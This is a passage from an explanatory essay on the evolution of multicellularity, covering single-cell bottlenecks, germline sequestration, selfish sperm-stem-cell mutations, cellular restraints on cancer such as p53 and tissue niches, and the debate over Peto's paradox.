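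This resembles cancer more than a mutant that only avoids the stalk does, because a cancer cell also gains by dividing faster throughout the body's growth. Taking spores from one spot seems to have acted as a mild bottleneck. But Inglis and colleagues admit that there were so few cheaters at the start that they may have missed them by choosing one spot on each plate.

### Animals that bud or split

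Many animals reproduce without a bottleneck at least some of the time. If bodies needed one in every generation, such animals should be rare or simple. *Hydra* buds off a new individual every few days and only occasionally reproduces sexually. Many sea anemones, starfish, sea cucumbers and worms can split in two and regrow the missing parts. The bud or fragment that founds a new animal may contain thousands of cells, so it can carry a mixture of mutant cells into the next generation.

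The most extreme case in the 2022 review by Howe and colleagues is the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*. Laboratories have for decades kept asexual strains that reproduce only by splitting, and these seem to function as well as sexual strains. However, individual worms from asexual populations carry more variety in their mitochondrial DNA than those from sexual ones, so selection among their cells has more variation to act on.

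A 2024 study tested the idea more broadly by comparing 129 lineages of animals, plants, fungi and algae. Species that always passed through a single cell did not have significantly more cells or cell types than species that could also bud or split, but they tended to set their germline apart earlier.

This is evidence against the claim that complex bodies need a bottleneck every generation, but they may still need one sometimes. Howe and colleagues classed a species as lacking a strict bottleneck if it could bud or split at all, even if it usually reproduced through eggs.

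Occasional bottlenecks may be enough. Suppose a mutant lineage starts as one cell in a million and its share grows by 10 percent each time an animal splits. It would make up fewer than three cells in a million after ten splits, and about 1.4 percent of cells after 100. Reproducing through an egg every ten or twenty generations would therefore keep the lineage rare, by putting the mutants into bodies of their own.

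Some bottlenecks are also easy to overlook. In many volvocine algae, a daughter colony develops inside its parent but still grows from one cell. A plant branch grows from one or a few stem cells, so a mutation may fill one branch and be absent from the next. A cutting from such a branch contains many cells, but they may all descend from a recent common ancestor.

Neither explanation clearly accounts for flatworms that have reproduced by splitting for decades without producing an egg. Perhaps mutant cells that could exploit a worm are very rare, or worms that carry many of them die before splitting. Perhaps the worms also have other ways of restraining mutant cells. Researchers could find out by sequencing single cells from the same line of worms over many splits and checking whether the mutants that spread make the worms less healthy.

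Splitting into multicellular pieces can favor cooperation even more than returning to single cells does. In *Minor variations in multicellular life cycles have major effects on adaptation*, Isaksson, Brännström and Libby (2023) modeled threads that grow to 16 cells and then break into either two halves or 16 single cells. They then introduced mutations that slow cell growth but improve the survival of the pieces.

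Under the two sets of conditions examined most closely, such mutations could take over in 77 and 72 percent of the tested combinations of cost and benefit when threads split in half. When threads broke into single cells, the figures were 61 and 18 percent. They were lower because a single cell must double four times to rebuild the thread and a half only once, so growth matters more, relative to survival, in the single-cell life cycle.

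By the model's formula, if three-quarters of the pieces survive, a mutation that raises their survival by 10 percent is as beneficial as 24 percent faster growth in threads that split in half, but only as beneficial as about 4 percent faster growth in threads that break into single cells. The bottleneck still separates mutants from other cells, but it doesn't guarantee that selection will favor cooperative cells.

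### Other reasons to start from one cell

Even if the bottleneck suppresses conflict, it may have evolved for another reason. Single cells are easy to disperse, which Bastiaans and colleagues mention as a possible original advantage. Sex is another possible reason, because an egg and a sperm fuse into a single cell.

Lewis Wolpert and Eörs Szathmáry proposed in 2002 that starting from a single cell also makes development easier to coordinate. Cells in an embryo form reliable patterns by signaling, which works best if they all have the same genes and respond by the same rules. If bodies formed from mixtures of cells, a new mutation might end up in one animal's liver and another's brain, and it would have to be useful on average across all the combinations. In an animal that grows from one cell, a mutation only has to be useful when every cell has it.

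This explanation predicts that mixtures should develop badly even if no cell is selfish. Jahan, Scott and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dictyostelium* in *Testing the coordination hypothesis*. They mixed each of 30 evolved lines half and half with its ancestor. The lines had evolved from ten wild clones without a social stage, so selection had not favored exploiting other cells in fruiting bodies.

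Before forming a fruiting body, the amoebae crawl toward light as a slug. Slugs from the mixtures traveled about as far as expected, and mixing three evolved lines together made no difference either. The mixtures produced more spores than expected, but a smaller share of those spores came from slugs that had migrated. Jahan and colleagues interpret this smaller share as a partial failure of coordination, because migration normally helps spores disperse.

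That interpretation is uncertain. The migrating slugs produced about as many spores as expected, and their share fell because the cells that stayed behind produced more. The extra spores would be harmful only if they came with some other disadvantage, such as shorter stalks, which the team did not measure. A slug is also much simpler than an animal embryo, so a weak effect in slugs doesn't rule out a strong one in embryos.

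The two explanations are compatible, since growth from one cell could both reduce conflict and simplify development. But if coordination was the original benefit, the prevalence of bottlenecks among complex organisms would not by itself show that selfish cells threatened early bodies.

### Why the bottleneck cannot prevent cancer

Queller, West and Fisher have the better case on whether selfish cell lineages build up from one generation to the next. In the slime mold and fungus experiments, cooperation decayed when unrelated cells mixed and lasted when they didn't. But the experiments don't show whether a large, long-lived body can do without other controls, and Buss and Michod's argument is strongest on that question.

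A bottleneck acts only when a new organism begins. After that, the egg's descendants divide and mutate for the rest of the animal's life, and their shared origin does not slow a mutant that divides faster than its neighbors.

In the earlier inequality, the disadvantage *s* takes effect only when bodies reproduce or fail to. Until then, the mutant has its advantage *a* inside the body, with no penalty for the damage it does. The next egg will exclude the tumor, but this doesn't help the patient.

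The bottleneck can also let a selfish mutation through. Some mutations make the stem cells that produce sperm divide faster, so these mutations become more common in a man's sperm as he ages. If a sperm carrying one fertilizes an egg, every cell in the child carries the mutation, which can cause a serious developmental disorder. Because all the child's cells carry it, selection between individuals can then act against the mutation, but only after a child has been born with the disorder.

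## What setting the germline apart protects

Starting each generation from a single cell does not determine which cell that will be. If any dividing cell can become an egg or sperm, a mutant lineage that takes over a tenth of the body can also found about a tenth of the offspring. Many animals prevent this through germline sequestration, the early and permanent separation of the germline from the soma.

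### When the separation happens

In the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the fertilized egg divides unequally, and certain granules pass to only one of the two daughter cells, as they do again at the next three divisions. Michod describes how one cell then holds the granules and gives rise to all the worm's eggs and sperm. This cell divides once, and its daughters multiply only after the larva hatches.

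Other animals separate the two lineages at different stages. Howe and colleagues give these timings, along with evidence that the body cannot replace a lost germline:

| Animal | When the germline separates | Evidence that the separation is strict |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | after four cell divisions | embryos that lose the precursor cells grow gonads without eggs or sperm |
| Sea urchin | between the third and fourth divisions | same result |
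| Mouse | about 6.5 days after fertilization | experiments confirm that adults cannot replace the germline |
| Human | several weeks after fertilization | girls are born with all their egg cells |

After this point, mutations in the soma cannot reach the next generation, so defection there has no long-term reward.

Setting the germline apart does not prevent tumors, because a mutant cell in the gut divides just as fast whether or not the animal has a separate germline. The alga *Volvox carteri* has a second safeguard, which is that its somatic cells stop dividing. Michod notes that biologists have found no "cancer-like" *Volvox* mutants, meaning mutants whose somatic cells regain the ability to divide but not to found a colony. Animals that renew their skin and blood cannot use this safeguard, because they need somatic cells that divide.

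### Reducing conflict

Buss thought that animals evolved to set the germline apart early because cell lineages competed to reproduce. The earlier the germline separates, the less time a selfish mutant cell has to arise and get into it.

Michod turned this argument into a model in 1996 and, with Nedelcu and Denis Roze, extended it in 2003. As in his earlier models, one gene determines whether cells cooperate or defect. A second gene, the modifier, has an old version that lets every cell contribute to reproduction and a new version that sets some cells aside as a germline. The new version controls how many cells are set aside, when, and how often they divide afterwards.

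An organism without a germline has fitness *k*(1 + *βf*), where *k* is its number of cells, *f* is the share that cooperate and *β* is the benefit of cooperation. With a germline, fitness becomes

*W* = (*k* − *c*)(1 + *βf*ₛ)

where *c* is the number of working cells that the germline costs and *f*ₛ is the share of somatic cells that cooperate. The germline reduces the working body but passes on fewer mutants. If the organisms reproduce asexually, the new version spreads when cooperating organisms that carry it leave more cooperating offspring than those that don't.

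Michod's main example has 30 divisions, three mutations per thousand divisions and a 5 percent advantage for defecting cells. Under these conditions, about 14 percent of the cells in an adult organism that began as a cooperator are defectors. Without a germline, the same share of its offspring start as defectors.

The best time to set cells aside depends on how one counts the cost. If *c* is the number of germ cells produced, the organism does best to set aside one cell at the first division and never let it divide again. If *c* is the number of somatic cells that the germline's founders would have produced, setting one cell aside at the first division costs half the body. The following simplified calculation uses the second cost, with a single germ cell that never divides again and an equally cooperative soma in every row:

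| Divisions before the cell is set aside | Chance that it is a mutant | Share of the body lost | Cooperating offspring, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 3% | 95% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 15 | 5.6% | 0.003% | 94% |
| no germline | 14% | 0 | 86% |

Michod likewise found that an intermediate time is best under this cost. The model therefore doesn't predict that earlier is always better.

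Michod's argument also needs a very high mutation rate. With one mutation per million divisions, defecting cells would make up only 0.005 percent of the adult, so a germline that took up one ten-thousandth of the body would do more harm than good. Michod defends the high rate by arguing that mutations in many genes can cause defection, but reaching the rate in his example would require about three thousand such genes.

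Even then, more than half of the benefit in the example comes from avoiding ordinary mutations. Mutants with no advantage in replication would still make up about 9 percent of the adult's cells after 30 divisions, because copying errors accumulate. Finding that an animal limits divisions in its germline therefore would not show that selfish cells were the reason.

### Keeping a clean copy

Another explanation is that setting the germline apart protects it from the damage that cells do to their own DNA. Mitochondria release reactive oxygen molecules as they produce energy, and these can cause mutations. Cells that do little work could therefore keep a copy of the body's genes with fewer mutations. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, credit this idea to Michod and Bendich. If the idea is right, a soma should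 evolve where useful work causes mutations, and germ cells should stay relatively idle.

Chase (2014) points out in *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?* that evolution of this kind is usually far too slow to watch in living organisms. Goldsby and colleagues instead used digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each world contained 400 organisms of up to 25 cells. Cells earned resources by performing logical operations, and once an organism had collected enough, it reproduced from one randomly chosen cell. Of the nine operations, one was harmless, but the others could introduce errors into the program of the cell that performed them. A cell could also run an instruction that barred it and its descendants from founding a new organism.

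When the operations caused no damage, few cells made themselves unable to reproduce. At an error rate of 0.00075 per instruction for each operation, an average of 72 percent of cells did so across 30 runs. These somatic cells performed 99 percent of the damaging work, averaging about 64 damaging operations each, while germ cells averaged 0.6. At error rates ten and a hundred times higher, somatic cells became less common again because the work destroyed the cells that did it.

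Some cells first took on most of the damaging operations while they could still reproduce, and their descendants later lost that ability. In a control experiment, the researchers spread the damage evenly over all the cells that could reproduce, so that no cell could avoid damage by leaving the work to others. Only about 6 percent of cells then became sterile.

Goldsby and colleagues also disabled the sterility instruction in some cells of the evolved organisms. These defecting cells spread at first because they could found offspring again, but they eventually died out because their offspring inherited damaged programs. In this experiment, having a soma led to conflict over reproduction, not the other way around.

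The experiment shows that damaging work can be enough to produce a sterile soma. It provides less evidence about sequestration, because it did not test whether setting germ cells apart early in development is better than doing so late.

The testis has a high metabolic rate and produces sperm throughout life, which Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016), in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, raise as an objection to the idea of an idle germline. But the male germline evidently has some protection other than idleness. Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, found that blood accumulated 7.6 times as many single-letter mutations per DNA letter per year as sperm did. Smoking and drinking were associated with more mutations in men's blood, but not detectably in their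 sperm.

That protection has limits. In *Chemotherapy and the somatic mutation burden of sperm*, Picciotto, Arenas-Gallo and colleagues (2025) found more mutations than expected for the man's age in 6 of 14 sperm samples collected after chemotherapy. One man had more than ten times the expected number, as many as would normally accumulate over about 250 years.

### Protecting the mitochondria

Radzvilavicius and colleagues look to eggs rather than sperm for the origin of germline sequestration. Mitochondria have their own DNA, which offspring usually inherit only from the mother. In animals from nematodes to mammals, females set aside their egg precursors early and keep them largely inactive.

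In their model, cell division has two effects on mitochondria. It adds copying errors, and it distributes the existing mutant mitochondria at random between the daughter cells. A cell's fitness is

1 − (*m*/*M*)²

where *m* is the number of mutant mitochondria and *M* is the total. A cell with 24 percent mutants has a fitness of 0.94. If it passes on the mutants unevenly, so that one daughter has 4 percent and the other 44 percent, their fitnesses are about 1.00 and 0.81. The average falls to 0.90, but selection can now favor offspring that grow from the better cell.

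Making eggs late in development produces more of this useful variation but also more copying errors. The model therefore predicts early sequestration only where copying errors are common compared with the damage that builds up over time in all cells, dividing or not. It also predicts that having more types of tissue makes early sequestration less likely, contrary to the idea that complex bodies need it. The theory suggests that many animals produce far more egg precursors than they use because the extra divisions restore some variation among the eggs.

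Sponges and corals fit the main prediction. They separate the germline late, as plants do, and *The intriguing evolutionary dynamics of plant mitochondrial DNA* reports that mitochondrial DNA in sponges and corals changes extremely slowly. But the article suggests that the timing of separation may affect how mitochondrial DNA evolves. If so, the low mutation rate could be a result of late separation rather than its cause.

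The model also leaves out selection among the mitochondria inside a cell, treating it as equivalent to a change in the mutation rate. Colnaghi, Pomiankowski and Lane (2021) later modelled this selection in *The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy dictates mammalian germline development* and found it important for producing eggs with healthy mitochondria. Experiments also support some form of selection in the female germline. In *Purifying selection during maternal inheritance of mammalian mtDNA depends on autophagy and bottleneck size*, Papadea and Larsson (2026) observed strong selection against protein-altering mitochondrial mutations as mother mice passed them to their offspring.

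It is less clear how well stored human eggs resist damage. *Endocrine and Molecular Mechanisms of Oocyte Aging*, a 2026 review, cites one study that found more mitochondrial mutations in the eggs of women aged 38 or over than in those of women aged 30 or under, and two others that found no increase with age. This matters because the theory predicts early sequestration only where stored eggs suffer relatively little damage.

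### Which animals keep the route open

Most major animal groups do not sequester the germline early. Howe and colleagues list early sequestration in vertebrates, molluscs, rotifers, arrow worms, a group of microscopic jawed animals, and the large group that includes insects and nematodes. Throughout life, sponges, *Hydra* and planarian flatworms keep cells that can become either soma or germline. Some starfish can regrow their gonads, and some segmented worms can form a new germline after splitting. The common ancestor of animals probably did not sequester its germline early, which would mean that animals became individuals without this safeguard.

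The conflict explanation does not fit this distribution well. Buss argued that plants can manage without a separate germline because rigid walls keep their cells from spreading, but sponges and corals also manage without one, and their cells have no such walls. The nematode *C. elegans* separates its germline after four divisions, even though mutant cells should be rare in it. An adult has only 959 somatic cells, so at one mutation per million divisions, only about one worm in 500 would contain a mutant of any given gene.

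In the 2024 comparison of 129 lineages, species that always start from one cell tended to separate the germline earlier, even though animals that bud or split should have the most to gain from a separate germline, because their mutant cells can pass to offspring in groups. The likely reason is that when an animal such as a planarian splits, each piece must be able to grow whatever it lacks, including gonads. A germline confined to one part of the body would leave the other piece sterile.

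Protection from damaging work also explains the timing of separation poorly. Sponges and *Hydra* have specialized cells that do much of the body's work, but they do not set their germline apart early. Mitochondrial quality is the only one of the three explanations that predicts when late separation should be favored. A good test would be to measure copying errors in planarians and sea squirts, which also separate the germline late and should have low error rates if the theory is right.

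### Germline parasites in a sea squirt

The best evidence that an open germline can be dangerous comes from strains of the sea squirt *Botryllus* that stop helping to build the shared body after two colonies fuse. The animal's blood carries stem cells that can produce both body tissue and reproductive cells, so one colony can end up maintaining a body that produces the other's offspring.

Unlike the cells of an ordinary tumor, these stem cells can pass their genes to offspring, so selection can make them better at exploiting partners over many generations. The kind of conflict Buss described can therefore occur in a living animal. But here it arises between colonies that grew from different eggs, so it does not show that new mutants within one body would be as successful.

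Howe and colleagues found no comparable parasites in *Hydra* or planarians, where one might expect selfish lineages to persist. This is weak evidence that none exist, because researchers have collected very little data on selection among cells in these animals.

### Selfish mutations in the testis

Setting the germline apart keeps somatic cells out of it, but the stem cells that produce a man's 150 to 275 million sperm a day can still compete with one another. Geneticists first recognized that harmful mutations can spread through this competition by studying Apert syndrome, a developmental disorder that is more common in the children of older fathers.

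Neville and colleagues sequenced 81 sperm samples from men aged 24 to 75 to find out how widespread such selection is. Their method reads both strands of each DNA molecule, so it can distinguish a mutation in a single sperm from a sequencing error. They found 40 genes with more protein-changing mutations than chance would produce, judging by the number of mutations that leave proteins unchanged. Of these genes, 31 had not previously been identified as under such selection. Most of the 40 are associated with developmental disorders or inherited cancer risk in children.

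| Share of sperm | At age 30 | At age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Known driver mutation | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Likely disease-causing mutation, observed | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Likely disease-causing mutation, expected without selection | 0.73% | 1.6% |

The fivefold rise in driver mutations fits the idea that mutant clones grow with age. The excess of disease-causing mutations is harder to interpret, because it was already 2.8-fold at age 30 and barely higher at 70. Known drivers accounted for only about a third of the disease-causing mutations, and ordinary mutation for another third. Neville and colleagues attribute most of the rest to selection on genes they have not yet identified, but part of it could come from an underestimate of the ordinary mutation rate.

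Data from families support the main finding. Seplyarskiy, Moldovan and colleagues (2025), in *Hotspots of human mutation point to clonal expansions in spermatogonia*, analyzed new mutations in 54,715 sets of parents and children recruited because of rare conditions. Such children carry more harmful mutations than other children, but this excess has a limit. If a disorder affects at least 1 percent of children, studying only affected children can make a mutation that causes it look at most 100 times as common as it is. Some mutations exceeded that limit, which suggests that sperm carried them unusually often.

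Using this and other tests, the team identified 40 candidate genes. In the sperm data, mutations that disable the candidate genes were about 17 times as common as expected, and the mutations that make proteins overactive were about 500 times as common. The two studies' gene lists overlap only partly. Eleven of the family study's candidates met the sperm study's strict test for significance, though the rest, as a group, also had more disabling mutations than expected.

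Fathers of children with developmental disorders caused by new mutations do not seem to have unusual testes. *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk for developmental disorders* (Neville, Neuser and colleagues, 2026) reports sperm sequencing from 127 such fathers. Known driver mutations appeared in 0.35 percent of sperm at age 30 and 2.0 percent at age 60, much as in other men. Thirteen of the children had disorders caused by a likely driver mutation, but the researchers could not detect the child's mutation in any of these fathers' sperm samples. These children therefore probably did not inherit the mutation from an exceptionally large mutant clone.

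Six other fathers carried a harmful mutation in between 0.7 and 14.8 percent of their sperm. These mutations probably arose in the first weeks of the father's embryonic development, when a single mutant cell can still contribute to both soma and germline. Across the 110 fathers recruited without regard to a particular gene, early mutations like these made up about 8 percent of the estimated burden of disease-causing mutations in sperm. Known drivers made up 18 percent, and other rare mutations made up the remaining 74 percent. Selfish selection adds to the risk for children, but most of that risk comes from ordinary mutation.

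The testis shows conflict between cells and organisms more clearly than a tumor does, because cells in the testis can pass genes to future generations. Of the 31 genes in which disabling mutations were overrepresented in sperm, 27 had fewer of these mutations in the general population than expected, presumably because people who inherit them have fewer children. The other four, including *MIB1*, had more than expected. In these genes, selection between people seems too weak to remove the mutations as fast as selection in the testis adds them.

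Mutant clones remain small in the testis. Only 1 to 3 percent of sperm from middle-aged and older men carry a known driver mutation, compared with often 30 to 50 percent of cells in the skin, esophagus and lining of the womb. Neville and colleagues suggest that clones stay small partly because the testis has a low mutation rate and partly because its stem cells lie in narrow tubes that restrict how far a clone can spread.

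## What restrains cells within one lifetime

The narrow tubes of the testis confine mutant clones that might otherwise keep spreading. Other tissues need restraints too, because a mutant in the gut or skin can outgrow its neighbors even in an animal that began as one cell and set its germline apart early. Some restraints are policing, in which other cells detect, hold back or remove a defecting cell. Others operate inside the defecting cell or depend on the layout of the tissue.

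### Five ways to defect

Each of the five kinds of cellular cooperation in *Cancer across the tree of life* has its own form of defection, with examples from very different organisms:

| Kind of cooperation | What a defecting cell does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | divides when it should stop | flatworm tumors with abnormal numbers of dividing cells |
| Controlled death | survives when it should die | "immortal" tumors in fruit fly larvae |
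| Division of labor | loses its specialized form and function | a mutant mold that grows as a mass of unspecialized threads and invades nearby colonies |
| Shared resources | takes more than its share of the supply | earthworm muscle tumors full of blood vessels |
| Upkeep of the surroundings | breaks down the material between cells | clam gonad tumors that destroy connective tissue |

One tumor often combines several of these. Some corals develop smooth white tumors that grow fast, lose their specialized cells, destroy the normal structure around them and fill with extra food-carrying canals. Corals with these tumors reproduce less. In one Philippine survey, 39 percent of massive *Porites* corals had them.

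As of 2015, the standard list of cancer cells' abilities covered four of the five kinds but left out the loss of specialization. This was strange, because pathologists judge how severe a tumor is partly by how specialized its cells still look.

Controlled cell death is older than animals. Single-celled organisms have related processes, which seem to have served mostly as a defense against infection. The first animals therefore did not have to evolve every restraint from nothing.

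### Self-destruction

The best-known restraint on damaged cells depends on p53, the protein encoded by the gene *TP53*. A healthy cell constantly makes p53 and destroys it within minutes. When DNA breaks, enzymes that sense the damage stop this destruction, so p53 accumulates and switches on other genes. One encodes p21, a protein that halts cell division and allows time for repairs. Others can start apoptosis, in which the cell's mitochondria leak proteins that activate enzymes to take the cell apart.

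The number of working *TP53* copies affects how readily this happens. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome inherit one faulty copy and have a very high risk of cancer. Their cells self-destruct less often after DNA damage than other people's, according to the 2023 study *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*. *The Role of TP53 in Adaptation and Evolution* reports that mice with extra copies of the gene are significantly resistant to cancer.

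Mutations can disable this safeguard because it sits inside the cell it has to destroy. If each copy of *TP53* fails once in a million divisions, both will fail in the same division only once in a trillion. But a cell lineage can lose one copy now and the other years later. Once both are gone, further damage no longer triggers self-destruction, so the body also needs restraints that don't rely on the mutant cell.

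### Niches, layers and walls

The lining of the intestine discards most mutant cells whether or not anything detects them. A few stem cells sit at the bottom of each of its many tiny pits, called crypts. Their daughter cells move upward, divide a few more times, specialize and fall off the surface within about a week. A mutation in one of these daughter cells usually disappears with it.

Only a mutation in a stem cell is likely to last, and stem cells have little room to multiply. Signals at the bottom of the crypt, their niche, keep them unspecialized. A cell that leaves the niche normally specializes and stops dividing.

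Suppose a crypt has ten stem cells, and occasionally one divides and its daughter replaces another stem cell at random. Eventually one cell's descendants will fill the crypt. An ordinary stem cell has a 10 percent chance of being that cell. A mutant that divides 10 percent faster has a chance of about 15 percent, and even if its descendants take over, they occupy only ten places.

Small niches also weaken selection against less fit cells. A mutant that divides 10 percent more slowly still takes over a niche about 6 percent of the time, but it would almost never take over a large, well-mixed population. So a tissue that is good at containing fast-dividing mutants may be worse at removing slow-dividing ones.

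Animals have other ways to remove weak cells. In fruit flies, healthy cells divide and replace less healthy neighbors. In mouse embryos, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm go through several rounds of multiplication and elimination. Howe and colleagues describe this as competition without conflict. The cells are close relatives, so even the genes of the losing cells do better if the healthiest cells build the body. But a mutant can also win by dividing too fast, and the same process then helps a tumor to start.

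Neighboring cells sometimes push a mutant cell out of the layer in which cells divide. Immune cells recognize some of the remaining mutants by abnormal molecules or signs of stress on the mutants' surfaces, and kill them.

A rigid wall holds every plant cell in place. Plants develop many abnormal growths, including galls, which bacteria, viruses and insects can cause. Some gall cells keep multiplying after the bacteria that transformed them have gone. More than 100 plant families also develop fasciations, which are broad, flattened and disorganized stems.

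These growths rarely kill the plant, probably because they stay where they started. A gall also lacks proper vessels for water and nutrients, so cells at its edge may die. Plants can often replace a damaged branch too, which an animal can't do with a liver.

Plant cell walls may not completely stop tumors from spreading. *Cancer across the tree of life* cites reports of strands of tumor tissue extending from plant tumors, and of bacteria-free tumors at a distance from the original tumor. It adds that nobody has studied this systematically.

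### Tying cooperation to survival

A mutant cell gains nothing by defecting if the same mutation also damages something it needs to survive. Biologists use the term pleiotropy when one gene affects two or more traits. Bentley, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*, modeled how pleiotropy could protect a group.

Each cell in the model can have a cooperative trait, which helps the group but slows the cell's own division, and a private trait, which helps the cell survive. A third trait links the other two. When the link is active, a mutation that disables one trait also disables the other with probability *ϕ*. Groups start from one cell, grow to about 200 cells and then keep replacing those that die. Mutation disables each trait about once in 10,000 divisions.

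With no link (*ϕ* = 0), defecting cells made up a quarter of the group by about day 25. This took until day 40 with *ϕ* at 0.5, and did not happen within the 50-day simulation with *ϕ* at 1. In the model, the two traits have equal and opposite effects, so a cell that loses both has no advantage over its neighbors. Real links could be stronger, because a cell that loses cooperation may die.

The researchers then let many groups compete. Groups with the link kept working longer and left more offspring groups, so the link spread. The link became important once a group went through 5,000 to 10,000 cell divisions in its lifetime. At the model's mutation rate, that many divisions produce on average 0.5 to 1 mutants that have lost the cooperative trait. The link still evolved when the researchers added a germline.

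An earlier model by dos Santos and colleagues led to the opposite conclusion. In that model, pleiotropy evolved only where kin selection already favored cooperation, and it added almost nothing. Bentley and colleagues reply that the model's groups broke up too soon for defecting cells to do much harm. When they made the groups last longer, pleiotropy raised the level of cooperation in this model too.

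This is a good answer for long-lived groups, and the two models conflict less than they appear to. In the 2022 model, neither the pleiotropic link nor cooperation evolved when the cells in a group were nearly unrelated. Pleiotropy therefore adds to the protection that relatedness provides but cannot replace it.

Cancer biology supplies the best real examples of mutations that promote cancer but also trigger a response that restrains the mutated cell. Losing the gene *Rb*, which restrains division, can trigger apoptosis. Overactive *ras* genes, which promote division, can push a cell into senescence, a lasting halt to division. Other cancer-promoting mutations make a stem cell specialize. But one gene commonly affects many traits, so these links may have arisen for reasons unrelated to defection. A tumor can also break these links one at a time, for example by losing *TP53* as well as *Rb*.

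Mutations that would harm a cell living alone can also spread when cells live in a group. For example, mutations that make cells readier to self-destruct can spread because a body easily replaces the cells it loses, whereas a lone cell that kills itself leaves no descendants. Once such mutations have accumulated, a cell would have to reverse several of them to live independently again. If it needed three reversals at once, and each happened once in a hundred million divisions, all three would occur together only once in 10²⁴ divisions.

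Such a cell, like a sterile worker ant, has little to gain by leaving the group. This safeguard stops a cell from leaving the body, but a tumor cell can stay and live off the body's blood supply.

### Did policing make the transition possible?

Honeybees show how far policing can suppress conflict. A queen mates with many males, so many of her workers are only half-sisters, which might lead them to lay eggs of their own. Some do, but other workers quickly remove the eggs. Workers also control which larvae become queens, by raising them in special cells and feeding them royal jelly. Howe and colleagues compare these controls to the niches that confine stem cells and to the immune system's removal of mutants.

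However, honeybee queens began mating with several males only after permanently sterile workers had evolved, so this policing probably did not cause colonies to become individuals. *Polistes* wasps can form colonies by aggregation, and a strict hierarchy limits who reproduces, yet they have never evolved permanently sterile workers. Howe and colleagues conclude that enforcement can reduce conflict but is unlikely to suppress it as completely as a major transition requires.

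Bentley and colleagues think internal safeguards may have mattered much earlier. In their simulation, strong pleiotropic links spread almost as soon as cooperation did. But each simulated group had 200 cells and kept replacing them for about 20 cell generations, or roughly 4,000 divisions in all. The first animal groups were probably much smaller, so few of them would have contained a defecting mutant.

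Closely related cells probably formed small groups first, then needed restraints as the groups grew larger and lived longer. Some components of these restraints already existed, since single-celled choanoflagellates have a relative of *TP53*. A gene can therefore predate the transition even if its use against defecting cells came later.

### Do larger animals have better defenses?

If selection among organisms built these defenses, they should be strongest in large, long-lived animals, which need them most because they have more cells and more time to accumulate mutations. In 1977, the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that humans have about a thousand times as many cells as mice and live more than 30 times as long, yet the two species' risk of cancer is not very different. Biologists call this Peto's paradox.

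Suppose that a cell needs four mutations to become cancerous and that mutations arise at the same rate in mice and humans. As long as a cell's risk is small, it rises with the fourth power of time, so living 30 times as long multiplies it by 810,000. Humans also have a thousand times as many cells, which would make a human's risk about 810 million times a mouse's. Since risk can't exceed 100 percent, these assumptions imply that either mice would almost never get cancer or nearly every human would die of it young.

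Within a species, larger individuals do get more cancer. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that taller people get more cancer than shorter people. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that larger dog breeds have higher cancer mortality. One possible reason is that breeders enlarged these dogs too quickly for better defenses to evolve.

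Comparing species is harder. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) used records of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species, including post-mortem records for 11,840. It counted cancer only if a veterinary pathologist thought it had contributed to the death. Cancer met this criterion in 57 percent of examined kowaris (small Australian marsupials), but in none of 196 blackbuck antelopes or 213 Patagonian maras (large rodents). A doubling of body mass was associated with a 3 percent reduction in risk, for example from 3.82 to 3.71 percent, but this association was not statistically significant.

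Diet seemed to matter more than size. Mammals that often eat other mammals had the highest cancer mortality. Vincze and colleagues suggest that cancer-causing viruses or other pathogens in raw meat might be responsible, though lack of exercise in zoos or a high-fat diet could also contribute.

In the preprint *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (2023), Compton, Harris and colleagues analyzed 16,049 necropsies of 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, counting tumors whether or not they had killed the animal. The share of animals with any tumor, benign or malignant, rose by 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in body mass, but the rise was not significant for malignant tumors alone. The journal version, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), confirms that a link between mass and malignancy appeared only after controlling for the length of gestation.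 With that control, the preprint puts the increase at 0.68 points per tenfold rise in mass, or only 3.4 points between a 10-gram animal and a one-tonne animal.

In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed published data on 263 species. They modeled the number of tumors in each species instead of the percentage of animals with tumors. They argue that percentages underestimate malignancy relative to body size when malignancy varies widely between species, and that percentages do not evolve as the usual statistical models assume. Malignant tumors were significantly more common in larger species in all four groups of animals, and the researchers declared the paradox false.

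Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, then reanalyzed the data from both of the other teams and found opposite trends in mammals:

| Analysis | What it counted | Result for larger animals |
|---|---|---|
| Vincze and colleagues | deaths to which cancer contributed | no significant difference |
| Compton and colleagues | malignant tumors at death | slightly more, with gestation held equal |
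| Butler and colleagues | malignant tumors at death | more |
| Dujon and colleagues, mammals | malignant tumors at death | more |
| Dujon and colleagues, mammals | deaths to which cancer contributed | fewer |

Both trends could be real, because a tumor may have to grow larger to kill a large animal, and zoos may take better care of large animals. But the data are limited. When Dujon and colleagues reshuffled the number of necropsies among species without changing each species' tumor rate, the rise in malignant tumors was significant in 42 of 50 trials. The fall in cancer deaths was significant in 45 of 50 trials under one measure of mortality and 30 of 50 under another. They conclude that the data can neither confirm nor refute the paradox.

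The disagreement is partly about what the paradox is. Butler and colleagues took it to mean that cancer does not increase with size at all. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, and Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, reply that Peto was asking why cancer does not increase by orders of magnitude. They are right about the original argument, and a rise of a few percentage points still leaves us to explain why almost all of the predicted increase is missing.

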